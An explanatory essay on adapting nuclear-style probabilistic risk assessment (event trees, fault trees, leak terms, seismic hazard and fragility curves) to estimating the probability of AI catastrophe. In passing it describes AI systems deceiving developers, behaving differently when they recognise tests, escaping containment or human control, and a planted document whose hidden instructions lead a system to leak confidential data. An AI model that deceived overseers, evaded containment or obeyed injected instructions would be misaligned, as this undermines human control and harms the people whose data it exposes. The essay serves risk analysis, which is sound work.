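# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe with probabilistic risk assessment and expert judgement

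## What probabilistic risk assessment is and why AI inputs are mostly judgement

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the ways a system can reach a bad outcome and calculating how likely and how harmful each one is. Engineers use it for disasters that happen too rarely for past cases to show how likely they are, such as a melted reactor core or the loss of a spacecraft. They split the disaster into stages, give each stage a probability, and combine these into a probability for the whole disaster. The founding document is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Engineers often call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

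Researchers now want to use the same method on AI. The bad outcome might be a cyberattack or biological attack carried out with an AI system's help, or the loss of human control over the system itself. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers to model and estimate such risks with "state of the art" methods, but as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, nobody has settled what the state of the art is. The arithmetic carries over from reactors with little change, but the inputs are harder to get. Reactor engineers took many of theirs from operating records, while most of the inputs for AI have to come from expert judgement.

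### The definition of risk

The usual definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they write, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

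People often shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick think the short version is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose a system has three mutually exclusive scenarios: a 10% chance of 10 deaths, a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of 100,000. The expected number of deaths is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, but the total alone doesn't show that 100 of those deaths come from the rarest scenario. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to add up the probabilities starting from the worst scenario. This gives a 0.1% chance of at least 100,000 deaths, a 1.1% chance of at least 1,000 and an 11.1% chance of at least 10. These points trace what they call a risk curve. The curve matters in practice because, as Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, an expected value is not enough for someone who gives extra weight to extreme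 losses.

The list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the reactor study said they worried less about the accidents on the list than about the ones it left out. Kaplan and Garrick agree that this is a problem and add a category called "other", which covers every scenario nobody thought of and gets its own probability. This kind of category is called a leak term. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence about its size, which is that the missing scenarios have not happened yet. If they had, the analysts would have listed them.

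### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forward in time. It starts from an initiating event and forks wherever a barrier can hold or fail. One of the accidents that NRC studied in 1975 begins when a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. An emergency cooling system then has to take over, or the core can melt. If it does melt, the containment building may keep the radioactivity in for a while or may fail early. With invented numbers, the tree looks like this:

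- A pipe breaks once in 1,000 years.
- Given the break, emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100.
- Given a melting core, the containment fails early 1 time in 10.

The worst path needs all three, so its frequency is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million per year. The multiplication follows the rule p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A), which Paté-Cornell calls essential to every calculation of this kind. Because of the "given A", the 1 in 10 is the chance that the containment fails when the core is already melting, which may be far higher than the chance on an ordinary day.

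A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and it can supply the probabilities for the event tree's forks. Suppose that emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply fails. Each pump fails 5% of the time and the power supply fails 0.75% of the time, all independently. An AND gate combines the two pumps by multiplying their failure probabilities: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. An OR gate then combines that result with the power supply by adding the two probabilities and subtracting the overlap: 0.0025 + 0.0075 − (0.0025 × 0.0075) = 0.00998, or about the 1 in 100 used in the event tree.

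The calculation can also go badly wrong at the AND gate. If the same careless crew maintains both pumps, the second might fail in half the cases where the first does. The gate then gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times the figure for pumps that fail independently, and emergency cooling fails about 3 times in 100.

The diagrams are not specific to reactors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an event tree that begins when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. The tree forks on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid. Drawing such a tree is quick, but the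 paper gives no probabilities for the forks.

### Rates, periods and two kinds of uncertainty

Initiating events usually come as a frequency, a number of events per year. A frequency can be larger than one, since a company may receive thousands of phishing messages a year. A probability cannot, and it means little until one states the period or the operation that it covers. If events arrive at a constant rate λ per year, the probability of at least one in T years is

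P = 1 − e^(−λT)

At a rate of one event per hundred years, the probability of at least one event in 30 years is 26%. A 10% probability over 50 years corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.2% per year. Readers have to convert one expert's one-year figure before comparing it with another's 50-year figure. A constant rate is doubtful for AI. If the rate rises as systems improve, the sum of the yearly rates replaces λT, and the same 10% could include almost no risk in the first years and much more later.

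Any such rate involves two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell explains with a die. If the die is known to be fair, everyone knows the chance of each face, and only the result of the throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that would remain even if one knew all the rates. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are uncertain, and this lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. Two people may both put the chance of a six at one in six, one because she has tested the die thoroughly and the other because he knows nothing about it. Forty sixes in the next hundred throws should change his estimate a lot and hers much less.

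AI mostly involves the second kind. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to missing historical data, gaps in risk analysis, developers who know more about their models than outside researchers can, and training procedures that produce hard-to-interpret models.

People have long disputed whether it is legitimate to express ignorance as a probability. Kaplan and Garrick settle the dispute by using "frequency" for the measurable result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. They define the scale of belief with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. An expert who gives a safeguard a 0.05 chance of failing is as confident that it will fail as that a blindfold draw will produce one of the first fifty coupons. Defined this way, a probability can apply to an event that can only happen once. They answer the usual complaint about insufficient data by arguing that someone without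 enough data has nothing to use except probability. That is a good reason to write down judged numbers, but it does not make them accurate.

### Where the reactor studies got their numbers

Like AI analysts today, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study team lacked data on the accidents it was assessing. The study said the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured". About 50 American plants of the relevant type were running, and none had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years. The search for accident probabilities had by then gone on for decades, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people three years, cost about four million dollars, and drew on methods from the Department of Defense and NASA. Its executive summary put a person's chance of dying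 in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary after an outside review, but the method remained in use.

Probabilistic risk assessment could work for nuclear reactors without any observed meltdowns because engineers had data on the parts. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to estimate their failure rates. Where a part was new, engineers could look for data on a similar one elsewhere. Paté-Cornell names the reactors of the Navy's early submarines as the best such source for the first power plants.

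Fifteen years later, in December 1990, NRC published *Severe Accident Risks*, known as NUREG-1150, a study of five plants. One aim was to quantify the uncertainty in its results, which answered a principal criticism of the earlier study. The teams entered a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity and carried it through to the result, where other analysts would have used a single best estimate. For the quantities that mattered most and had no accepted data, NRC convened seven panels of three to ten experts. The panels followed a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, known as expert elicitation.

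Even so, much of the input was still data. Equipment failure rates and the frequencies of initiating events came from operating experience at all commercial plants, and the teams substituted a plant's own record where it differed significantly. The panels judged questions such as how often coolant pump seals would fail, or whether operators in a long accident would improvise a recovery. That was enough judgement for NRC to class the final distributions as subjective too, and the same must apply even more strongly to any AI assessment.

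NRC also listed what these studies measured poorly, including wrong actions by operators, differences in how seriously managers take safety, several parts failing from one cause, and sabotage. These factors are peripheral in a reactor study, but they may make up almost all of a pathway to AI catastrophe (a chain of events that leads from an AI system's abilities or behaviour to the disaster).

### Why AI is harder

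Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, just as nobody had observed a reactor catastrophe in 1975. But reactor analysts had decades of maintenance records for parts such as pumps. The larger problem for AI is that no comparable record exists for stages such as "a terrorist group obtains a working protocol" or "the developer fails to notice that the model is deceiving it".

AI systems also change faster than analysts can assess them. NRC described the five plants it studied as they stood in about March 1988 and published 33 months later. The delay did little harm because a reactor does not change much in that time. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and Jackson and colleagues warn that improvements can suddenly shift the probabilities. Old test results and incidents then come from systems that few people still use.

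Attackers also learn, which pumps do not. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where the failure of the first hundred attempts informs the next one, so a model that treats attempts as independent underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. The error can be large. If each of 100 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If the attacker doubles the chance per attempt after every 20 attempts, that figure rises to about 46%. Defenders also learn and repair what an attack has exposed, so the model can also overestimate the chance of a breach.

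Finally, AI analysts have no detailed design to work from, because developers create these systems by fitting billions or trillions of parameters to data. Reactor analysts had piping and instrument diagrams, which show what each part is for and what depends on it. According to Jackson and colleagues, classical PRA assumes that analysts can broadly identify the failure modes in advance. Analysts cannot list every way a general-purpose system could fail in an open-ended setting, and a language model can fail in ways that hide the error in its output.

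### What can be measured and what experts must judge

Some measurements do exist. In most cases they cover part of an input and leave the rest to judgement.

| Input | What one can measure today | What experts must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of an AI system to do a task in the pathway | Success rates on benchmarks and in simulated attacks | Success against a real, defended target |
| Frequency of attempts | Partial counts from incident records | How many more people will try as AI makes it easier |
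| Strength of safeguards | The share of test attacks that get through | The share that gets through once attackers adapt |
| Uplift, the increase in a risk that is due to AI | Differences between people with and without AI in experiments | Whether the difference holds for determined actors outside the laboratory |
| Tendency of a system to evade control | Behaviour in tests | Behaviour in use, above all if the system can recognise a test |
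| Size of the harm | Damage in past incidents | Harm from an event larger than any on record |

Capability tests are the most plentiful evidence, but Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model and never its output, since a capability is only a source of risk. A score helps to show whether a model has a capability, but not how often anyone will use it or what would follow. The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper also worried that models reach the top of the scale, that developers can game the tests, and that laboratories report results in forms that others cannot compare. They saw more promise in exercises closer to real conditions, such as the cyber ranges (simulated networks to attack) of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

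Incident records describe real events, but their contents depend on what people choose to report, and developers may prefer to publicise successes. An entry may confirm that an attack happened but omit which tools the attacker used. Vulnerability trackers typically omit AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. Estimating uplift also requires knowing how attackers perform without AI, and such cases become hard to find as more attackers adopt it unnoticed. Jackson and colleagues expect that eventually only experiments with recruited participants may be able to provide this comparison.

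Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. It is slow and expensive to collect, open to bias, and usually needs a structured session with an experienced facilitator. It also depends on the other two kinds of evidence, because experts struggle to give informed numbers without data to calibrate on. An assessment therefore relies most on judgement where tests and records are scarcest, which is also where experts have the least data to inform it.

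## Defining the catastrophe and listing the pathways to it

Experts can give comparable probabilities only if they have the same event in mind, and "AI catastrophe" is too vague for that. One expert may picture a pandemic started by terrorists with a chatbot's help, while another pictures a takeover by machines. If their numbers differ, nobody can tell whether they disagree about AI or about what the term means. Analysts therefore have to define the end state, the outcome whose probability everyone is estimating, before they can list the pathways that lead to it.

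### Fixing the end state

A usable definition specifies the type of harm, its size, the time period, the AI systems covered and the conditions experts should assume. The two hypothetical definitions below both fit the ordinary meaning of "AI catastrophe".

| | Mass-casualty attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths from a deliberate attack that would have failed without an AI system's help | AI systems that no government or group of governments can overrule or shut down |
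| Size | At least 40,000 deaths within a year of the attack | Worldwide, for at least ten years |
| Period | The attack takes place in 2027–2031 | The loss of control begins before 2100 |
| Systems | Any model open to the public by 2031 | Any AI system, including those nobody has designed yet |
| Conditions | No new law on AI and no war between major powers | None, so experts must forecast laws and wars too |

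An attack that kills 100,000 people in 2029 meets only the definition on the left and a bloodless takeover in 2060 meets only the one on the right, so an average of the two answers would not describe either event. Experts also need different knowledge for each. They have to judge how many groups want to kill on this scale, which skills those groups lack and how quickly health authorities would respond to an attack, whereas loss of control depends on what goals future systems will have, whether tests would reveal those goals and how much power people will hand over to the systems.

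The definition needs the words "would have failed without an AI system's help" because it would otherwise include attackers who only used a chatbot to translate an email. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) deal with this by first estimating the risk without AI and then how much AI increases it. They note that this comparison doesn't carry over directly to loss of control, which can't happen without AI.

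The size of a catastrophe should be defined with a number because people use words like "catastrophic" for very different losses. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. It reserves "globally catastrophic" for the top level, so a pandemic somewhat worse than Covid-19 would not qualify. The scale also covers financial damage, and at four of the six levels one death counts the same as $10 million. Any end state that combines different kinds of harm contains an exchange rate like this, and analysts should state it openly. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only the economic damage from cyberattacks over the next 12 months. That is easier to check, but heavy damage in that year could come entirely from ordinary fraud and extortion.

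Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors record whether an estimate covers a single build of a model or a whole product series, including expected future versions. An estimate for one build is weak evidence about the risk from the developer's next model. Assessors also record the period the estimate covers, such as one year or five, and assumptions such as "no direct internet access".

A conditional estimate is easier to give than an unconditional one, but it applies only if its condition holds. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% if governments pass no new law and 3% if they do. If the chance of no new law is 40%, the unconditional probability is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 3% = 5%. A reader who sees only the 8% may mistake it for the unconditional probability.

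### Starting from the AI system

Analysts can look for pathways by examining the system itself. Wisakanto and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit, divide what they examine into four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as microbiology
- affordances, meaning what the system has access to and how people can reach it
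- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer.

Assessors take one aspect of an AI system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and ask which harms become possible. They consider both a system that succeeds at something harmful and one that fails at something people rely on. They can also look at pairs of aspects, since knowledge of software flaws, for example, is more dangerous in a system that can run programs.

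They then trace each pathway in both directions. One forward example starts with a system that can add outside documents to its stored information. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, the system stores it, and during a later query it follows the instructions and sends confidential data to a stranger. A backward example starts with the mass manipulation of a society. This would take detailed models of human psychology, which in turn require strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Tracing backwards helps check the forward results because it can uncover pathways that don't begin with an obviously dangerous ability.

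Finally, assessors estimate the probability of each step, combine these estimates and place the scenario in an odds band. Most bands are a factor of ten wide, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A table converts each pairing of severity and odds into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands are sensible because people distinguish poorly between small probabilities, but the conversion loses information at the top of the scale. A globally catastrophic scenario gets a 9 at any probability above 1%, so a 2% chance and an 80% chance of 500 million deaths get the same score.

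The headline result is the highest risk level that any scenario reached, not the overall probability of catastrophe. If team members still disagree after discussion, they use the highest well-justified estimate. Ten independent pathways with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to catastrophe, yet their highest risk level is the same as for one of them alone. The result is therefore useful as a warning about the worst pathway found, but finding the total probability requires combining the individual scenarios.

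The main strength of this approach is breadth. It can identify accidents, slow damage to institutions and combinations of abilities that a list of familiar threats would miss. Wisakanto and colleagues give up depth for this, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". The drawback is the number of scenarios. Their published taxonomy contains about 60 aspects, which form roughly 1,800 pairs, and each pair could produce several scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the result systematic but "potentially overwhelming". The quicker versions use only ten groups of aspects. Even the full version is incomplete, and its developers acknowledge on their project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, that mapping every pathway is impractical.

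### Starting from the attack

Murray and colleagues instead start from the attack and ask who carries it out, against whom, and by what route. For cyberattacks, they take the actors from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They take the targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the routes from an analysis of real attempts to use AI in attacks.

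These lists give 560 combinations. Quantifying one can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so a single panel could need almost 47 years for all of them. Murray and colleagues therefore drop implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour attacks that have been common in the past. They also check that the selection covers three ways AI can help attackers: making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, and making new kinds of attack possible. Cybersecurity experts review the choices.

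This produces scenarios concrete enough for experts to use past cases as a starting point. But Murray and colleagues admit that it favours kinds of attack that have happened before. It could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of worm (a program that spreads by itself). They argue that such novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is a fair defence of an estimate of yearly damage, but a much weaker defence of an estimate of catastrophe. No AI catastrophe is on record, so a filter that favours common attacks may remove the pathways that could cause one. Murray and colleagues also think their method probably understates the total harm when a few extreme events cause much of it, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

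Accidents fit awkwardly into a scheme built around attackers. Murray and colleagues expect their method to work for loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. An assessment of catastrophe could use the aspects for a broad first search, then divide the deliberate attacks it finds by actor, target and route.

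### Screening and grouping

Analysts can screen out many pathways using the definition of the end state. If it requires 40,000 deaths, they can set aside every pathway that cannot plausibly kill that many people, however common it is. Low probability is a riskier reason to drop a pathway, because small probabilities add up. Dropping 200 pathways that each have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance may remove up to 0.2 percentage points from the total probability. Analysts should record what they dropped and add an allowance for it to the result.

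Grouping scenarios shortens the list further, but analysts must decide whether each estimate covers the whole group or one example from it. A scenario in which one criminal gang attacks one hospital network may be a good example of attacks on health care, but it is far less probable than the whole group. Experts can estimate the group's probability directly, or analysts can scale up from the example and explain how they did it.

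The same pathway can also appear on the list under several names. Suppose thieves steal a model and use it to shut down a power grid. One analyst lists this as model theft, another as a cyberattack and a third as infrastructure failure. If each entry gets 2%, the sum is about 6% for a risk of 2%. The taxonomy of Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately allows such overlaps to avoid gaps. Duplicates don't raise the result if it is the maximum of the entries, but they do if it is the sum.

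One remedy is to sort the pathways by a feature that has only one value for each pathway. Analysts could use what started the catastrophe: a person who intended harm, an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, or an error that neither intended. The power-grid case would then count as a deliberate attack, whatever else happened afterwards. Analysts would also need a written rule for classifying borderline cases.

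Different pathways can share a stage. Suppose two kinds of attack both require a stolen model, which attackers have a 10% chance of obtaining. Once they have it, each attack has an independent 50% chance of success. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is 0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5%. Treating the two pathways as independent, each with a 5% chance, would give 9.75%, which is too high because both depend on the same theft. Murray and colleagues likewise calculate a shared stage once before combining the branches that depend on it.

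### Missing branches

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether experts who review a list of pathways notice what is missing, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The participants, who included experienced mechanics, imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

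The cases from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". If people with the full tree assigned 40 of the 100 cases to those three branches, people with the shorter tree should have put 40 more cases under "other". They added far too few. *Fault Trees* reports that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". It also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two branches. The way analysts group pathways can therefore shift the estimates even if the list covers the same events.

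Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing cases. People may fail to think of causes missing from the tree, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust the tree because it looks credible. They found evidence that failing to think of missing causes is a broad problem, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes adds to it.

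AI experts are unlikely to be better than mechanics at noticing what a list leaves out, because mechanics can recall many cars that wouldn't start, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Organisers can at least ask experts to write down their own pathways before showing them the official list. Having separate groups work without contact would also help, since one group may think of a pathway that another missed.

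### The leak term

Whatever remains unlisted goes into the leak term, Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. If the listed pathways have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the leak has probability ℓ, and all are independent, the probability of the end state is

P = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With listed pathways that come to 4% and a leak of 1%, the total is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or just under 5%.

Choosing a value for ℓ is harder than including it. The absence of a catastrophe so far gives only a weak upper limit. If catastrophes occurred at a constant average rate of one every ten years, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in a decade. AI systems have also changed so much that the early years of the past decade provide little evidence about the next.

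Smaller incidents can also help estimate the leak, which is the probability of catastrophe from unlisted pathways. Analysts can take a list of pathways written some years ago and check how many later incidents it covered. If it covered eight out of ten, and if such lists miss catastrophes about as often as they miss incidents, unlisted pathways contribute a quarter as much as listed ones. If listed pathways contribute 4%, the leak would then be 1%. However, such lists may miss catastrophes more often, because a catastrophe may well come from a stranger source than a typical incident.

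Analysts can also ask experts for the probability of the whole end state before showing them any pathways. If the experts say 10% and the listed pathways later add up to 6%, the implied leak is about 4%. The gap might equally mean that the first answer was too high, so the comparison works better as a check than as a measurement. Because these methods are all rough, analysts should enter the leak as a range and show how the total changes across it.

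Murray and colleagues acknowledge the importance of a leak term but set theirs to zero for simplicity. Adding a pathway can't lower the probability that at least one pathway leads to catastrophe, so if the estimates for the listed pathways are correct, their combined probability is a lower bound. In practice, omitting the leak term pushes the total down, but the total may still be too high because analysts may have overestimated some pathways, counted others twice or made an error in the model as a whole. Experts may also have implicitly allowed for unlisted pathways when they judged a broad stage such as "the attackers gain access", in which case a full leak term would count those pathways again.

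The leak matters most when the listed risks look small. Suppose a developer's safeguards cut the probability of catastrophe through the listed pathways from 2% to 0.1%, while the leak stays at 1%. The total falls from about 3% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of what remains comes from pathways that nobody has described.

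## Dividing a pathway into hazard, sequence and fragility

Each pathway on the list needs a probability. The event tree for a broken pipe gave every barrier a single chance of failing, which is reasonable if one broken pipe is much like another. Earthquakes vary far more, and a cooling pump may survive almost every tremor but fail in most strong shocks. Its chance of surviving "an earthquake" therefore means little unless we know how strong the earthquake is. AI safeguards have the same problem, because a filter that stops a bored teenager may not stop an intelligence service.

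Reactor engineers deal with this through seismic PRA, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Seismic Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) divides into three parts. Seismologists estimate the hazard, meaning how often shaking of each strength occurs. Structural engineers estimate the fragility of each piece of equipment, meaning the probability that shaking of a given strength makes it fail. Systems analysts then work out which sequences of failures would damage the reactor core. The agency considers the method mature enough to guide decisions about reactors, although it expects large uncertainties to remain.

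The range of strengths matters because engineers design a reactor to withstand earthquakes only up to a chosen strength, the "safe shutdown" earthquake. The NRC points out that a risk assessment also has to consider stronger ones.

### The hazard curve

The hazard curve H(a) gives the yearly frequency of shaking stronger than a, which is usually the peak acceleration of the ground as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity, g. If shaking at a site exceeds 0.1 g once in 1,000 years and 0.2 g once in 10,000 years, shaking between those two strengths has a frequency of 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009 per year.

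Seismologists first identify the faults and zones that could produce earthquakes. They use catalogues of past earthquakes to estimate how often each source produces each magnitude, then calculate how much the shaking weakens on its way to the site and how the local soil changes it. Where the evidence allows several answers, they draw several hazard curves and weight each one. Two organisations drew separate sets of curves for American reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC considered both equally valid, so it reported seismic results for each.

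Even this hazard estimate depends partly on judgement. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that analysts must extrapolate from short earthquake records to the very rare events that matter for a reactor. The largest magnitude a source can produce is hard to estimate in regions such as Europe, where large earthquakes are infrequent, and earthquakes there often strike on faults that nobody had recognised as active.

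### The fragility curve

The usual fragility model starts from the capacity A of a part, the ground acceleration at which it fails. Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, write it as

A = A_m × ε_R × ε_U

A_m is the median capacity. The other two factors are lognormal random variables with a median of one, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. The first, ε_R, represents randomness, since two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can do different damage. The second, ε_U, represents ignorance of the true median capacity. Their spreads, β_R and β_U, correspond to aleatory and epistemic uncertainty respectively. Testing more pumps of the same design would shrink β_U but not β_R.

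The probability of failure at acceleration a is then

F(a) = Φ( [ln(a / A_m) + β_U z] / β_R )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z sets the confidence level. Setting z = 0 gives a best-estimate curve, which reaches 50% when a equals A_m. Setting z = 1.65 gives a higher curve, and engineers are 95% confident that the true failure probability lies below it. Averaging over the uncertainty measured by β_U gives a mean curve, Φ( ln(a / A_m) / β_C ), where the combined spread β_C is √(β_R² + β_U²).

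Salmon and Whittaker plot an example with A_m = 0.47, β_R = 0.23 and β_U = 0.20. At an acceleration of 0.23, about half the median capacity, the best-estimate curve gives a failure probability of roughly 0.1%, the mean curve 1% and the cautious curve 5%. The curves differ only because of uncertainty about the part's strength. Engineers use this acceleration, 0.23, as a one-number summary of the part's strength and call it the "high confidence of low probability of failure".

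Much of the evidence for these curves comes from deliberate tests. The NRC used manufacturers' qualification tests, failure data from independent laboratories, a military testing programme, design reports and a large survey of experts.

### From the two curves to a frequency

The failure frequency of a part combines the two curves:

f = ∫ F(a) |dH/da| da, over all a from zero to infinity

H falls as a rises, so its slope is negative and the formula takes the absolute value. The term |dH/da| da is the yearly frequency of shaking with a strength in the thin slice between a and a + da. The formula multiplies the frequency in each slice by the chance of failure at that strength, then adds up the results.

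The spread of the fragility curve can matter as much as its median. Suppose that H falls tenfold each time a doubles. It then follows a power law with exponent m ≈ 3.3, and the integral comes to

f = H(A_m) × exp(m²β_C² / 2)

For the sample part above, f is about 1.7 times the frequency of shaking stronger than the median capacity. If β_C were twice as large, the factor would be nearly 8. Weak shaking is so much more common than strong shaking that even a small chance of an unusually weak part adds a lot to f. Uncertainty about a barrier's strength therefore raises its expected failure frequency, even if the best estimate of its strength stays the same.

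### Where the accident sequence enters

A reactor core rarely melts because one part failed. An accident sequence consists of an initiating event and the failures of the systems that should have responded to it. NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation* works through one such sequence, not involving an earthquake, for the Surry plant in Virginia. The plant loses its outside power supply, which happens 0.0994 times a year. Two diesel generators each fail to start with probability 0.0133, while a third is busy supplying the neighbouring reactor. Nobody restores outside power within an hour (probability 0.44) or gets a failed generator running (0.90). A relief valve sticks open and drains the cooling water (0.0675), and the operators fail to open the valve to a backup tank (0.0762). Multiplying these numbers, along with two factors close to one for equipment that works as intended, gives 3.4 in 100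 million per year. This is only the most likely of the 216 combinations of failures that make up the sequence.

An earthquake would change many of those numbers. Budnitz, Davis and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluation of Potential Severe Accidents During Low Power and Shutdown Operations*, studied earthquakes at the same plant during refuelling. They expect strong shaking to break the ceramic insulators in the plant's substation, and assume that outside power does not return in time, so the 0.44 becomes 1. Because both generators would shake at once, they also assume that if one fails, so does the other, whereas the ordinary calculation multiplies two separate chances. People are also less reliable after an earthquake, and analysts commonly account for this by modifying the error rates for ordinary accidents, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

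The failures in the sequence thus depend on a, and the F(a) in the integral has to be the probability that the whole sequence follows from shaking of strength a. For barriers that must fail one after another,

F(a) = F₁(a) × F₂(a, given that 1 has failed) × F₃(a, given that 1 and 2 have failed) …

In real plants, the combinations of failures that damage the core are more complicated. Budnitz and colleagues cite the Zion plant, where an earthquake damages the core if any one of six parts fails, or if a seventh fails together with any one of three others. If each of the ten parts had an independent 1% chance of failing at a given strength of shaking, the chance of core damage would be 5.9% from the six single parts and only 0.03% from the pairs. Repeating the calculation at every strength gives a fragility curve for the whole plant, which analysts combine with the hazard curve.

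Risk also depends on the length of exposure. Budnitz and colleagues put the frequency of core damage from earthquakes in the refuelling states they examined below one in a million per year, partly because the plant spends only 6.6% of its time in those states.

### Translating the parts for AI

The same division can describe a pathway to an AI catastrophe. The table below maps the terms by analogy with the seismic formulas. This mapping is untested and does not come from a published AI assessment.

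| | Earthquakes and reactors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Strength of the shaking at the site | How hard a challenge is for the barriers to withstand |
| Hazard | Yearly frequency of shaking stronger than a | Yearly number of challenges more severe than s |
| Sequence | Equipment and operators that must fail before the core melts | Safeguards and defences that must fail before the end state |
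| Fragility | Chance that a part fails at each strength | Chance that a barrier fails at each severity |

A challenge is any event that tests the first barrier, such as a terrorist's request for help with a pathogen, an attempt to steal a model, or an AI agent's attempt to leave the environment its developer restricts it to. A challenge's severity is separate from the harm that follows. An expert team's attempt to steal a model is a severe challenge even if it fails completely and does no harm.

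Murray and colleagues use a similar division, multiplying the frequency of attacks by the probability that every step succeeds and by the resulting damage. However, they use "hazard" to mean a dangerous capability of the AI system. They also split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, which helps prevent counting errors. If 50 groups make four attempts each, there are 200 attempts, and the fragility must be the chance of failure per attempt. If analysts count 50 campaigns instead, the fragility must cover everything a group tries during its campaign. Counting campaigns is often easier to defend, because one group's repeated attempts are not independent.

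Murray and colleagues also collect something that resembles a fragility curve. For a given step in an attack, they ask experts how likely it is to succeed if the attacker has an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty and interpolate between the answers. The resulting curve shows how the chance that a defence fails rises with the AI system's ability. The experts' ranges around each answer reflect their lack of knowledge and so correspond to β_U.

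The horizontal axis of a seismic curve is the strength of shaking, which varies from one earthquake to the next, so the analyst integrates over all strengths. On Murray and colleagues' curve, the horizontal axis is the ability of the AI system. A particular system has only one position on that axis, so the analyst reads off one value. An analyst could get a closer equivalent of the seismic curve by holding the AI system fixed and asking the same question about different attackers, for example those at each of the five levels of RAND's scale. The hazard would then be the yearly number of attacks from each level.

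### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a powerful AI agent inside a containment system that limits what it can reach. A challenge is an attempt by the agent to act outside those limits. If containment fails, society's defences, such as other organisations' security teams and government agencies, can still stop the agent before it causes a catastrophe. All the numbers in this example are invented.

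| Severity of the challenge | Challenges per year | Containment fails | Society's defences then fail | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Serious | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Extreme | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Total | 11.1 | | | 0.0026 |

Each row's result is the product of its first three numbers, and the sum of these results replaces the integral. The total of 0.0026 per year means about one catastrophe in 385 years if nothing changes. Extreme challenges contribute 77% of this total, although they make up less than 1% of all challenges.

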